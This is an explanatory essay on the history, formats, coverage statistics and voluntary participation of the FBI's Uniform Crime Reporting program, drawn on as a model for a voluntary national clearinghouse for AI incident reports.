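# Voluntary incident reporting to a national clearinghouse: the FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting program and AI incident databases

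## The FBI's crime reporting program and the idea of an AI incident clearinghouse

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects national crime statistics through its Uniform Crime Reporting (UCR) program. Since 1930, police agencies across the United States have sent their crime figures to the FBI, which puts them into a common format and publishes the results. More than 19,000 federal, state, county, city, university and tribal agencies are eligible to take part, but no federal law requires them to. *Bridging Gaps in Police Crime Data* (Maltz 1999) reprints the monthly reporting form, which carried a notice that agencies were "not required to respond".

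An office like this, which receives reports from many organizations, puts them in one format and publishes or shares the results, is a clearinghouse. Researchers and policymakers have discussed a similar one for artificial intelligence, to which companies would report incidents in which their AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Such reports could help developers avoid repeating failures, reveal new risks and, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds, help insurers price policies. A voluntary AI clearinghouse would rest on the assumption that reports from willing participants can represent the whole country, and the UCR program is a long-running test of that assumption.

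### How the police chiefs came to count crime

In 1870, Congress called on the attorney general to gather national crime statistics, but no framework for collecting them existed, as the FBI recounted in the program's 75th year. Each city kept records in its own way. *Uniform Crime Reporting and Community Policing* (Banas and Trojanowicz, 1985) quotes the president of the police chiefs' association complaining in 1905 that anyone who tried to add up the cities' annual reports got misleading results. By 1911 he had a sharper complaint, that people were using those reports to compare cities, "to injustice of the police generally".

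The association, now the International Association of Chiefs of Police, set up a Committee on Uniform Crime Records in 1927. J. Edgar Hoover, director of the then Bureau of Investigation, sat on its advisory group. The committee studied state criminal codes and police record-keeping, and then, by the FBI's account, wrote standard definitions for seven main classes of offense, so that "burglary" would mean the same thing in every state. The association used Rockefeller money to publish a manual in November 1929. Its first bulletin came out in January 1930, with figures from 400 cities in 43 states.

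According to Maltz, the police chiefs wanted national crime statistics because newspapers often manufactured "crime waves." Crime in any one city rises and falls unpredictably, and a national series would put a bad month in context and ease the pressure on the local chief. That pressure had also made the numbers less accurate, since some departments responded to it by recording fewer crimes than people reported to them.

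Banas and Trojanowicz give a less charitable account of the chiefs' motives. In decades of the association's convention proceedings, they found discussion of crime statistics alongside complaints about patrolmen who gossiped outside saloons or slept under porches. They conclude that the chiefs wanted a tool for disciplining the rank and file and running an efficient department, and "never sought purity in crime statistics". The two accounts are broadly compatible, because in both, the people who would do the reporting wanted the program for their own reasons and built it before any government asked them to.

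The chiefs proposed the Bureau as the permanent home because it already kept a central file of criminal identification records and had offices nationwide. According to the FBI's *Taking the Pulse of Crime...76 Years and Counting* (2006), Congress authorized it to collect and distribute crime records on June 11, 1930. The Bureau took over that September. Congress had not given it the power to demand reports, so its field chiefs recruited agencies through their acquaintance with local police. The number of agencies reporting rose from 800 to 1,400 within four years, and to 5,700 by 1956.

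Maltz writes that coverage was still too thin to describe the nation, so until 1958 the FBI published its tables by city size and did not add them up to a national figure. By his chronology, the first national crime rate came 28 years after the first bulletin, though the FBI dates its first estimates to 1936.

### From a patrol officer's report to the annual publication

Suppose that in May 2025 a man robs a convenience store in a small Illinois city and shoots and kills the clerk. An officer files a report in the police department's records management system, a database that the department runs for its own purposes. The national record is meant to be a by-product of that system. According to the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025), the department keeps whatever it needs locally and forwards only the fields that the FBI asks for.

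The department classifies the offense after the preliminary investigation, based on what the police know at that point, and disregards any later verdict from a jury or coroner. If the sheriff or the state police help with the case, the city department normally still files the report, so that the same killing isn't counted twice. If the department hands the whole investigation to another agency, it deletes its own report and the other agency files a new one.

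Agencies' data then goes to a state program. In the late 1960s, a few states that already compiled their own statistics offered to collect data from all their agencies and forward it to the FBI, and by 1999 Maltz counted 44 that did so. The FBI requires these programs to follow its definitions and deadlines, assign staff to help agencies with quality checks, cover more than half the agencies in their territory, and hand over all the UCR data they collect. Some agencies, with permission, skip the state program and send their data straight to the FBI, which calls them direct contributors.

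FBI staff look for gaps and for counts that seem out of line with an agency's past. Officials at one state agency told Maltz they called these errors "tent poles" and "craters". The routine has changed little. In February 2026, the Illinois State Police's *Reported Crimes in the Nation (2025 Data)* (2026) warned that the FBI would ask contributors to verify sharp rises and falls and would follow up on missing data. The bulletin gave a deadline of 11:59 p.m. on April 1.

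The store robbery would then have appeared in August 2026, about fifteen months after it happened, in a compilation called *Reported Crimes in the Nation*. The compilation has four parts: national estimates and trends, tables of detailed incident data, hate crimes, and officers killed and assaulted. The FBI changed its name from *Crime in the Nation* to reflect that police agencies supply the data. The 2025 edition covers agencies serving 96.2 percent of the population, which does not mean that it includes 96.2 percent of crimes.

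An agency with no hate crimes to report, for example, can file a zero report stating that none occurred in the period. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) notes that without a zero report, nobody could tell a jurisdiction with no hate crimes from one that had failed to report.

### One robbery, one killing, two formats

What the published figures reveal about the dead clerk depends on the format that the department uses.

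In the older format, called summary reporting, the agency sends a monthly sheet with a total for each type of crime. Under the hierarchy rule, when one incident involves several offenses, the agency counts only the most serious, with a few exceptions such as arson. Murder outranks robbery, so the store case adds one to the month's murders and nothing to its robberies.

Maltz traces the rule to the 1930s and a wish to avoid counting the same event twice. Emily Hanson (2021), in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, a Congressional Research Service report, thinks it probably stems from the limits of paper forms. Because of the rule, nobody can work out from monthly totals what fraction of robberies end in a death, which a shopkeeper might like to know.

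The newer format is the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which the FBI began using in 1989. The agency sends a separate record for each incident, listing up to ten offenses. Christman and Piquero wrote *New and Better Crime Data for the Nation* when they headed the FBI's criminal justice information division and the Bureau of Justice Statistics. They use the same example of a murder during a robbery, for which NIBRS keeps both offenses. It also links them to details of the victim, offender, weapon, stolen property, location and time. NIBRS takes full incident records for 71 offenses, whereas summary reporting took counts of reported crimes for ten.

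Reporting in this detail requires a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. The FBI defines an incident as one or more offenses that the same offender, or a group acting in concert, commits at the same time and place. In one of the manual's examples, a bank programmer who siphons off $70,000 over 18 months has committed a single embezzlement, because the police can treat continuing activity against one victim as one transaction. Under the manual's rules, the force that is part of any robbery does not count as a separate assault.

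In 2025, 1,976 agencies still reported in the old summary format, years after the FBI had planned to stop accepting it. The FBI also converts NIBRS records back into summary form before calculating its national estimates, to keep them comparable over time. In those estimates, the Illinois case still counts as one murder and no robbery, even if the department reported both.

### What counts as an AI incident

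AI has no equivalent of the police chiefs' seven offense classes. Two of the most widely used definitions of an AI incident come from the organizations that run the best-known public collections. The two definitions differ on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that human editors maintain, counts an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The definition includes near misses, and the editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on every claim. They use a separate category, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. One of the database's examples is an article about research in which small alterations to street signs fooled machine-learning systems. It did not count as an incident because nobody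 had yet exploited the weakness.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if actual harm results. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the term "AI hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm.

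If a driverless car hits a cyclist, both the AI Incident Database and the OECD would count the crash as an incident. If the car misses her by a few inches, the AI Incident Database can still record an incident, but the OECD would classify the event as a hazard at most. Comparing the two totals without first separating out the near misses would repeat the mistake that the chiefs' president complained about in 1911.

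Agreement on what counts as an AI incident does not look close. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adopts a working definition that covers both harm and near misses, and notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions still diverged, with recent laws adding narrower categories of severe event. They also raise the counting problem that the FBI had to settle for crime, asking whether a recurring fault, or one model that harms many people across many deployments, is one incident or thousands.

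The near-miss dispute, at least, seems manageable, judging by how crime statistics handle attempts. Police departments report an attempted burglary under burglary, and in NIBRS a code marks it as attempted, so analysts can separate attempted burglaries from completed ones. An AI clearinghouse could likewise record near misses alongside incidents and mark them with a code, provided that everyone filled in the field.

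### Who would be doing the reporting

Most records of AI incidents currently come from outside AI companies. The public databases draw on news coverage and, in some cases, submissions from the public. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), each entry in that database needs at least one report to substantiate it. Laws in the European Union and some American states require certain companies to report serious events to the authorities. Voluntary hubs, to which developers would choose to send reports, most resemble the UCR program, but they are still mostly proposals.

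Police mostly report what other people did, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on its own product, and this difference limits the whole comparison. A department that reports 300 burglaries is not admitting any wrongdoing, and in most of those cases a victim outside the department knows about the crime and has a reason to want it on record. A developer's report could interest a regulator, a customer or a plaintiff's lawyer, and in some cases the developer might be the only party that knew anything had gone wrong.

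Police have a stake in the crime figures they report, because chiefs answer for the crime rate. Maltz cites press reports from 1998 of pressure to falsify the figures, or of actual manipulation, in Philadelphia, New York, Atlanta and Boca Raton. If agencies will distort numbers that merely reflect on them, it seems reasonable to expect that organizations will be more tempted to stay silent when a report describes their own failure. The closest police counterpart to an AI developer's incident report is probably a department's report on its own officers' use of force, and a department's willingness to report burglaries is a poor guide to its willingness to report that.

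## How coverage is counted and what 96 percent means

The FBI's 96.2 percent figure for 2025 measures population coverage, the share of residents whose police agency sent data. Agency participation, the share of enrolled agencies that sent data, was 87.3 percent in the same year. The FBI's headline figures omit a stricter measure, full-year reporting, which is the share of agencies that sent data for all twelve months.

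Suppose a county has one city police department serving 90,000 people and ten village departments serving 1,000 each. If only the city sends data, agency participation is 9 percent and population coverage is 90 percent. If the city sends January's data and then stops, neither figure changes, but full-year reporting drops to zero.

### Which agencies are missing

According to the FBI, 17,075 of 19,558 enrolled agencies sent data in 2025. They serve 328,918,006 of the 341,784,857 people in the territory of all enrolled agencies. The other 2,483 agencies serve 12,866,851 people, or about 5,200 each, compared with about 19,300 for each agency that took part. Population coverage (96 percent) is higher than agency participation (87 percent) because the missing agencies are mostly small.

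The FBI's *"Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2024" Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the denominator is the population served by agencies that could take part, not the national census count. The difference is slight because nearly everyone in the country lives in an enrolled agency's territory.

A few very large departments can greatly affect population coverage. In *Who Reported NIBRS Data in 2022?*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher puts the combined population served by the New York and Los Angeles police departments at 11 million. If only those two stopped reporting, population coverage would fall by about three percentage points, nearly as much as it is now reduced by all 2,483 missing agencies, while agency participation would fall by a hundredth of a point. Asher adds that as the big departments join the incident-based system, each additional agency adds less coverage for the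 same effort.

In 2021, the FBI stopped accepting summary data and coverage fell sharply. The FBI's *UCR Crime in the Nation 2022* puts agency participation for that year at 62.7 percent and population coverage at 64.8 percent. The 7,012 missing agencies served an average of roughly 16,700 people, not far below the 18,200 for those that took part. By Asher's count, only half of the twelve cities with a million or more people sent a full year of NIBRS data. Low participation and coverage percentages that are close together suggest that big departments are missing along with small ones.

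Missing agencies can also cluster in particular states. A later update to The Marshall Project's *See if police in your state reported crime data to the FBI* (2022) found nearly perfect participation in 17 states for 2022, but fewer than 10 percent of agencies participated in Florida and Pennsylvania. Those figures date from February 2023, before the final deadline, so some of the gaps may have closed. By the FBI's final count for 2022, the missing agencies served about 22 million people, roughly the population of Florida. The national percentage would have been the same whether those people were spread evenly across the country or all lived in Florida.

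### Agencies with no population

The averages above call for caution because the FBI lists some police agencies as having no population. To avoid counting residents twice, the FBI assigns each resident to a single agency. In Maltz's example of Cook County, Illinois, the sheriff's police are assigned the residents of unincorporated areas and of towns that hire them, but not those of Chicago, which has its own department. University, transit and park police usually work inside a city that already has a police department, so the FBI generally assigns them a population of zero. It usually does the same for state police.

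In 2025, 687 university and college agencies reported 3,073 violent crimes and 46,611 property crimes. Assuming these agencies are all counted as having a population of zero, population coverage would not change if they all quit the program. Agency participation would drop from 87.3 to 83.8 percent, and the record would omit nearly 50,000 crimes.

The effect can be much larger locally. Maltz imagines a rural county where a state police barracks handles half the crime reports. If the barracks misses the deadline, the county's published crime falls by about half, but its population still counts as covered if the sheriff reports.

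Agencies with no population also lower the average size of the missing departments. If half of the 2,483 missing agencies had no population, the other half would serve about 10,400 people each, twice the simple average of 5,200. The FBI's published totals do not show how many of the missing agencies have no population, so the simple average is only a rough guide to the size of a missing police department.

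### What an agency must send to count as participating

An agency can count as a participant for the whole year after sending one month of data. In a 2020 filing with the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal forms, the FBI counted every agency that had sent between one and twelve months of NIBRS data. For hate crimes, one incident report or one zero report in the year is enough.

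The FBI seems to apply the same rule to its headline figures. It published a count of 14,601 NIBRS agencies for 2024. The FBI's *Supporting Statement*, a later filing about the same system, lists 14,677 agencies that sent at least one month of 2024 data and 12,507 that sent all twelve. The published count is close to the first number and well above the second, so it must include agencies that sent data for only part of the year.

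The same filing gives the best available picture of full-year reporting. In 2024, 16,788 agencies had certification to report through NIBRS:

| Measure for certified NIBRS agencies, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at least one month | 14,677 of 16,788 agencies | 87.4% |
| Monthly reports received | 166,858 of 201,456 possible | 82.8% |
| Sent all twelve months | 12,507 of 16,788 agencies | 74.5% |

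Most of the agencies that didn't report for the full year reported for nearly all of it, and 622 missed only one month. Another 139 reported for only one month. Maltz found that in the 1990s some small agencies did this deliberately, because one month was enough to get their staffing numbers into the FBI's annual report.

The coverage rate also depends on which agencies are in the denominator. For 2019, the FBI reported NIBRS data from 8,500 of the 9,213 agencies eligible to use the new format, or 92 percent. Those 8,500 agencies served 146.6 million people, fewer than half of all Americans.

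The older summary data allow two ways of counting whether an agency reported for twelve months, which the criminologist Jacob Kaplan compares in *Chapter 10 County-Level Data*, part of his guide to the FBI's files. The usual method looks only at the last month for which an agency reported. *Chapter 10 County-Level SRS Data*, another version of the chapter, explains that an agency reporting only in July therefore counts as reporting seven months, and one reporting only in December counts as reporting a full year. Kaplan's own method counts the months each agency actually reported. In one year's data from before 2018, it lowered the number of full-year agencies from 14,451 to 14,017, or from 74.75 to 72.5 percent. The difference is small, but researchers can no longer check it, because in 2018 the FBI changed the relevant field so that every month appears as reported for every agency.

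The FBI applies a stricter test when it compares one year with the next. For its 2025 crime trends by city size, it used only agencies that had data for at least six of the same months in 2024 and 2025. For arrest trends, it required data for all twelve months of both years. About 68 percent of enrolled agencies (13,286) met that requirement.

It is possible to build the missing months into the coverage figure itself. The National Archive of Criminal Justice Data, which keeps the FBI's files for researchers at the University of Michigan, does this for counties with a measure called the coverage factor. In Maltz's example, a county has 500,000 residents, and an agency serving 100,000 of them sends only nine months of data. A quarter of the year is missing for a fifth of the people:

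coverage factor = 1 − (3/12 × 100,000/500,000) = 0.95

If participation requires only one month of data, the same county has 100 percent population coverage. The archive treats two months or fewer of data as no data, which would lower the factor to 0.80 in this example.

A national figure calculated this way would be lower than 96.2 percent. It might not be much lower, since every city agency serving a million or more people sent a full twelve months of data in 2025.

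### Coverage since 1930 and the source of "93 percent"

According to the FBI, the cities in the first bulletin, in January 1930, had 20 million inhabitants, or about a sixth of the country's population. Maltz believed that the agencies reporting in 1930, 1940 and 1950 covered less than 70 percent of the population, but he had not examined the data from that era. He suspected that much of it came from cities.

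Coverage then improved for decades. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, puts the typical coverage of summary reporting at 98 percent. That seems high for the whole period, because Maltz found that coverage had fallen to 87 percent by 1997, when the FBI left out six states' data. He expected it to return to "above 95%" once states had their new computer systems working.

The often-quoted figure of 93 percent probably comes from the 2022 data year. The FBI released that year's statistics on October 16, 2023, and NY1's *Violent crime decreased in 2022, FBI says* (2023) reported that 15,724 agencies had sent data, covering 93.5 percent of the population. The FBI had gone back to accepting summary data. According to *FBI releases 2022 Crime in the Nation statistics* in The Highland County Press, 2,431 agencies that had not yet switched formats supplied 16.6 percentage points of the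 total.

A second possible origin is Wikipedia's *Uniform Crime Reporting Program*, which gives 93 percent for 2003, from more than 16,000 agencies. Whichever year a writer has in mind, the number is now out of date.

| Data year | Population coverage | Agency participation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1930 | about 16% | not available | FBI |
| 1930, 1940, 1950 | probably below 70% | not available | Maltz |
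| Best years of summary reporting | above 95%, perhaps 98% | not available | Maltz; Council on Criminal Justice |
| 1997 | 87% | not available | Maltz |
| 2003 | 93% | not available | Wikipedia |
| 2021 | 64.8% | 62.7% | FBI |
| 2022 | 93.5% | 83.3% | FBI |
| 2024 | 95.6% | 86.3% | FBI |
| 2025 | 96.2% | 87.3% | FBI |

The older percentages are less certain than the recent ones, and it isn't clear that everyone calculated them the same way. The table is good evidence of the long rise and the sharp drop in 2021, but a difference of a point or two between distant years may not reflect a real change in coverage.

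### Who stayed silent from 1992 to 1994

In the mid-1990s, the Bureau of Justice Statistics checked which agencies were missing from the crime data because Congress had tied a program of local police grants to each jurisdiction's violent crime count for 1992 to 1994. A department with no data could lose grant money. Sue Lindgren of the Bureau describes the check in an appendix to Maltz's paper.

The FBI's files for those years listed 18,413 agencies. Over the 36 months, 11,700 of them (64 percent) sent data every month, 3,197 (17 percent) sent data for some months, and 3,516 (19 percent) sent none.

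The 19 percent figure overstates the gap in reporting. Of the 3,516 nonreporting agencies, 1,652 had another agency reporting on their behalf by the end of 1994. Another 1,027 had no assigned population, so they were probably state or special police. Some no longer existed. Maltz counts 866 regular police agencies that did not report in any of the three years, about 5 percent of regular agencies, though one of the appendix's tables implies 836.

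Nearly 70 percent of the 866 agencies were in cities with fewer than 10,000 people, but 199 served larger cities or counties, including three with more than 100,000 residents.

Lindgren later found that 15 percent of regular agencies had sent nothing for 1992 alone, and that reporting got worse in the following years. Since only about 5 percent sent nothing for all three years, many departments must have reported in some years and not others. A single year's participation rate is therefore a poor guide to how many agencies have the unbroken records that researchers need to follow crime in the same places over time.

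### What a roster makes possible

These calculations require a list of the agencies that the FBI expects to hear from. The FBI gives each agency an identification number and can check every month which agencies have not reported. The public AI incident databases have no such list, so nobody can calculate a participation rate for them.

The roster's most immediate use is to chase late reports. According to its 2020 filing, the FBI sends lists of missing reports to state programs and individual agencies twice a year and follows up. Maltz says that in the 1990s, FBI staff wrote to the larger agencies in January and February about months missing from their reports, and had contacted every late agency by early March. Since the FBI knows how many people each agency serves, it can focus on the agencies that most affect the national figures.

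Analysts can tell places with no crime from places with no data if they have a roster of agencies and those agencies file reports even when they have no crimes to record. In the 1992–94 files, 792 agencies reported for all 36 months and recorded no violent crimes.

Comparing the roster with the reports can also reveal lost data. Some police departments told the Bureau of Justice Statistics that they had sent their figures to the state program, but the FBI's files did not include them. Such an agency appears to have refused to take part, when in fact its figures were lost after it sent them.

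However, the list of agencies has to be kept up to date. Lindgren could not say with certainty which of the agencies that sent no reports had closed and which were simply not reporting. The size of the list also depends on who is counting and for what purpose. In a 2022 Federal Register notice, the FBI put the number of potential respondents at about 18,600, but in its crime summary for that year it counted 18,884 enrolled agencies.

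Changes to the roster of agencies affect the participation rate even if no agency changes its reporting. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of agencies sending data rose by 400, but the roster also grew by 230. If the roster had stayed the same size, the 2025 participation rate would have been 88.3 percent instead of 87.3 percent.

No roster can reveal crimes that are missing from the reports that do arrive.

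## Why police agencies report without a federal duty

Reporting to the UCR program is voluntary except for federal agencies, which Congress ordered to report in 1988. They have done worse than agencies that report voluntarily. The National Academies' *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2018) notes that federal submissions did not merit a section in the FBI's annual tables until the 2015 edition. That section took a year-long effort to get data from a very small set of agencies, some of them units of the FBI. According to the Department of Justice, 38 of 99 federal agencies (38 percent) had sent incident-based data for 2022 by January 2023, compared with 67 percent of state and local agencies.

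A federal duty evidently achieves little by itself, so the local agencies that report must have other reasons.

### Professional habit and follow-up calls

The National Academies panel attributed decades of high voluntary participation largely to trust. It argued that participation could not have lasted without good relations among local agencies, state programs and the FBI. The panel also found that federal officials had been reluctant to use either incentives, such as direct funding, or penalties, such as the loss of grants, because they wanted to respect the voluntary principle.

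Police also have a say in how the program works. In 2015, police representatives recommended retiring the summary format, an FBI advisory board endorsed the idea, and the director then approved it. *2012–2022 NIBRS Transition* (Gardner, Pope and Smith, 2022) lists the police chiefs' association and three other national groups of chiefs and sheriffs among the new format's supporters. A chief who ignores the program is therefore going against the profession as well as the FBI.

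It is hard to know how much trust and professional loyalty matter, because the panel's main evidence of trust was the participation that trust was meant to explain. Follow-up by FBI staff is easier to observe. Maltz reports that in the 1990s, when an agency that reported directly to the FBI sent figures that looked wrong, staff telephoned it if it served more than 100,000 people and might write to it if it was smaller.

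The FBI's attention to large agencies may have improved their reporting. Maltz (2006), in *Analysis of Missingness in UCR Crime Data*, examined about four decades of monthly records, starting in 1960, and found no missing data from agencies in cities of 250,000 or more. The gaps were mostly in small towns, universities, counties and special agencies. Maltz suggests that agencies with more crime probably have stronger statistical staff, and that the FBI urges agencies serving 100,000 or more people to complete their reports, but his data cannot separate these two explanations.

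### State programs

Only six states lacked a state reporting program in 1999: Indiana, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico, Ohio and Tennessee.

Maltz charted every state's population coverage from 1958 to 1997 and found declines in five of the six states. Coverage had generally been falling for two decades in Indiana and Ohio, was also falling in Mississippi, and had declined in Tennessee. New Mexico's coverage fell in the 1980s and recovered only in 1997. Missouri was the only one of the six with reasonably strong reporting throughout. Every state that Maltz described as consistently strong had a program.

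Three of the six once had programs but lost them in the 1980s. Ohio's closed in 1981 because of the state budget, and its police departments went back to sending figures directly to the FBI. The decline in reporting that followed is consistent with the idea that state programs help, but Ohio was probably also short of money for police clerks, which could also have contributed.

A state program can also lose all of its agencies' data at once. The FBI left Kentucky out of its published tables for 1996 and 1997, partly because of a damaged computer system. A Kentucky police department could have filed on time every month and still been missing from those tables. The Council on Criminal Justice's *The National Incident Based Reporting System* summarizes a meeting whose participants described many state programs as greatly understaffed and underfunded, so the risk remains.

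### State mandates and their penalties

State law may require a police department to report crime data even though federal law does not. From 1969 onward, more and more states passed laws requiring local agencies to send them crime data. Maltz counted 36 states with such laws in 1999 and found that very few agencies faced a penalty for ignoring them.

The National Academies panel reviewed state codes and listed at least 35 states as requiring local agencies to report. However, its own entry for North Carolina describes the program as purely voluntary, it inferred Maryland's general duty from a hate crime law, and it found the legal basis in Delaware unclear. Excluding those three leaves at least 32. The panel found no explicit duty in Florida, Massachusetts or New York, and nothing about crime reporting in Mississippi's code.

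By 2018, penalties were more common on paper than Maltz's account would suggest, but most were mild:

| State | Consequence for not reporting |
|---|---|
| Alaska | The state withholds grants |
| Arkansas | A fine of up to $500 for an official who knowingly fails to comply |
| Connecticut | The state notifies the town's chief elected official, and the agency can lose grants |
| Illinois | The failure counts against the agency when it applies for police camera grants |
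| Nebraska | Up to $100 a day, payable by the agency or its head |
| New Mexico | None specified |
| Oklahoma | The agency loses access to the state bureau's information and assistance |
| Pennsylvania | The agency loses its share of money from fines |

Nebraska's penalty could reach $36,500 over a year, but it applies only to willful or repeated failure to report. Missouri's penalty could be larger. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Uniform crime reporting system established*, an agency that has failed to report since the end of 2021 may lose state or federal money for law enforcement.

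A few states also took on some of the work or cost of reporting. Colorado's law provides for reimbursing agencies' reporting expenses. New Hampshire requires its agencies to report in the FBI's incident-based format, but it also requires the state police to provide a way to do so for any agency whose computer system cannot.

### Do mandates raise coverage?

Kansas law requires police to file a report on each offense within 72 hours of learning about it, while Montana's code does not spell out any duty to report crime. Yet the FBI left both states out of its published figures, Kansas for 1993 to 1997 and Montana for 1994 to 1997. Maltz attributes both gaps to new computer systems or the change to the incident-based format. Montana later recovered without a mandate, and 100 of its 110 agencies sent a full year of data in 2015.

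Arizona made reporting compulsory in 1992, partway through the period that Maltz charted. Its coverage was consistently strong before and after, so the law had little room to improve it.

Pennsylvania seems to offer even stronger evidence against mandates. Reporting there was voluntary until 2004, and Maltz rated the state's coverage as strong, with a slight recent fall. In 2021, after the state had added both a duty and a penalty, the agencies reporting in the new format served only 17 percent of its residents. The figure was 19 percent in New York, which had no explicit duty. Gardner and colleagues found the largest gaps in California and Florida. California has what the National Academies panel called arguably the most exhaustive reporting statute in the country, and Florida has no explicit duty. These figures cover only the new format, though, and an agency whose old computer system was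 not built to produce that data cannot do so just because the law requires it to report.

Florida's earlier record also suggests that changes to reporting systems can cause gaps in the data. Maltz judged the state's reporting strong from the 1970s on, apart from problems with the data for 1988 and 1996. According to the history that the National Academies panel quotes, several agencies could not handle revised data formats in 1988, and in 1996 the state switched from reporting individual incidents to sending summary totals twice a year.

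Illinois police were already sending figures that the FBI would not accept, so a stronger mandate would have produced more figures that the FBI could not use. In 1984, the state made its sexual assault law gender-neutral, while the FBI still defined rape as a crime against a woman, so the FBI rejected the state's rape figures. Illinois tried to adopt the incident-based format in 1992 and suspended the effort two years later. It went back to sending totals but did not apply the hierarchy rule, so a robbery that ended in a killing could count twice. As a result, the FBI published no complete data for Illinois from 1985 to at least 1997.

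The best evidence for mandates comes from the change to the incident-based format. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Completeness*, many of the states that managed the change well had laws requiring agencies to send incident-level data on time, and the states that struggled typically had none. But the successful states had also generally funded their state programs and helped local agencies with software, while the others typically had not, so the effect of the laws is hard to isolate. Mississippi poses the same problem. Three of its ten largest cities were missing from the FBI's tables in 2015, but the state had neither a mandate nor a recognized program, and the lack of either could explain the gap.

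These comparisons can't prove whether mandates work. A legislature that cares about crime data will probably both pass a law and pay for clerks, which would make mandates look more effective than they are. Another might pass a law because reporting is already poor, which would make mandates look less effective than they are. The dates also don't match, since Maltz's charts end in 1997 and the panel read the laws as they stood some twenty years later. A better test would compare the change in coverage after a new law with the change over the same period in similar states whose laws stayed the same. From the evidence here, a mandate seems likely to help mainly where agencies are able to report.

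### Federal money for record systems

In the 1970s, the federal Law Enforcement Assistance Administration gave states money to set up statistical centers, some of which ran their state's crime reporting program. About 20 states already had a history of nearly complete coverage. Maltz writes that the money "apparently" allowed another 12 to improve their coverage. His charts show coverage improving in the mid-1970s in Alabama, Georgia, Texas, Utah and other states.

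After the federal money declined, some of the centers closed or shrank, and the number of states submitting data on behalf of all their agencies dipped in the early 1980s. Maltz describes the gains in the 12 states as lasting, but says in a note that coverage in Tennessee began to fall once the funding ended. Most of the improvement seems to have survived, perhaps because the states had already built their programs and were willing to keep paying for them.

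The evidence that the grants improved reporting is based on timing, so Maltz's "apparently" is appropriately cautious. Because states were also passing reporting mandates during the 1970s, the charts cannot separate the effect of the grants from that of the mandates.

Federal agencies again helped pay for the recent change of format, awarding about $120 million to state programs and local departments. In the Council on Criminal Justice's *NIBRS Focus Group Key Themes* (2023), one police chief said that federal money covered about a tenth of the cost, perhaps $5 million for a $50 million system. A grant of that size helps departments that already want a new system but is unlikely to persuade others to buy one.

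### Grants that depend on crime counts

Local Law Enforcement Block Grants were the first federal money to depend on UCR data. In the mid-1990s, Congress tied each award to a jurisdiction's three-year average of violent crime counts. Maltz dates the law to 1994, but according to Lindgren's appendix to his paper, the formula became law in April 1996.

The first awards paid $216.62 per violent crime in most states, so a city averaging 300 violent crimes a year would have received about $65,000. In the least populous states, even a few crimes could make a large difference. A Vermont town needed only four violent crimes to qualify and would have received $2,321.17 for each.

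The Bureau of Justice Statistics calculated the awards from the raw figures agencies had sent. The law called for estimates where an agency had not reported, but the bureau had no time to make them before the first awards, so it handled the cases it learned of one by one. Failing to report could therefore cost a jurisdiction money. Lindgren found that 262 jurisdictions would have received larger awards if they had reported for more of the period. Another 84 cities would have qualified if all cities had reported at the same rate as those with complete records.

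The formula gave police departments a reason to report every month. Chiefs are usually under pressure to keep the crime rate down, but the formula rewarded higher crime counts, so a department could now, in principle, gain by exaggerating them.

Maltz hoped the grants might lead agencies to report more fully, but the early figures show no sign of this. The first awards used data from 1992 to 1994, before the grant formula existed, so the formula could not have influenced those reports. National coverage had fallen by 1997, but problems with new computer systems caused much of the decline and could have hidden a modest benefit from the grants.

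The most prominent grant of this kind today is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*, half of a government's award depends on the violent crimes its agencies report to the UCR program. If a police department doesn't report in a format the FBI accepts, its city or state may lose money.

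From fiscal year 2018 to 2021, the grant also required recipients that had not adopted the incident-based system to spend 3 percent of their award on adopting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Law Enforcement Agencies' Transition to the National Incident-Based Reporting* (2025) found no explicit set-aside in later years. The 2024 grant notice only "encouraged" recipients to keep working toward compliance to avoid risking their future eligibility.

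The old condition was unlikely to pay for much. Three percent of a $50,000 award is $1,500, but one small South Carolina department received a quote of up to $200,000 for a new system.

Congress could go further and withhold part of the grant from places that do not comply, as it already does with states that fail to adopt federal standards on prison rape. The Congressional Research Service's *Programs to Collect Data on Law Enforcement Activities* questions whether that would be enough, because the grant is probably a small part of local budgets and complying could cost a city more than the penalty.

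### Why agencies go silent

Most of the documented reasons for not reporting are mundane. Maltz found that some departments short of money cut clerical work to keep officers on the street. In others, the person who knew how to prepare the reports retired or was promoted, and the replacement had little training or gave the task a low priority. Natural disasters disrupted reporting at some agencies. New software also caused gaps, and some of the early incident-based systems could not produce the old monthly totals.

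Small agencies sometimes saw no point in filling out a form that would be almost all zeros. Railroad police and game wardens, for example, rarely come across the crimes that the FBI counts, and Maltz thought such agencies were less likely to have a routine for reporting them.

The reasons had changed little by 2023, when the Department of Justice reported that agencies said they lacked money for new record systems, had too few trained staff, and struggled with slow procurement and badly designed software. The FBI offers a free online form, but agencies with more than 25 incidents a month found it time-consuming to enter each one by hand.

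Only one item on the department's list concerns how the numbers would look. Some agencies worried that crime would seem to rise once the hierarchy rule no longer applied. An FBI study put the actual increase at 2.4 percent.

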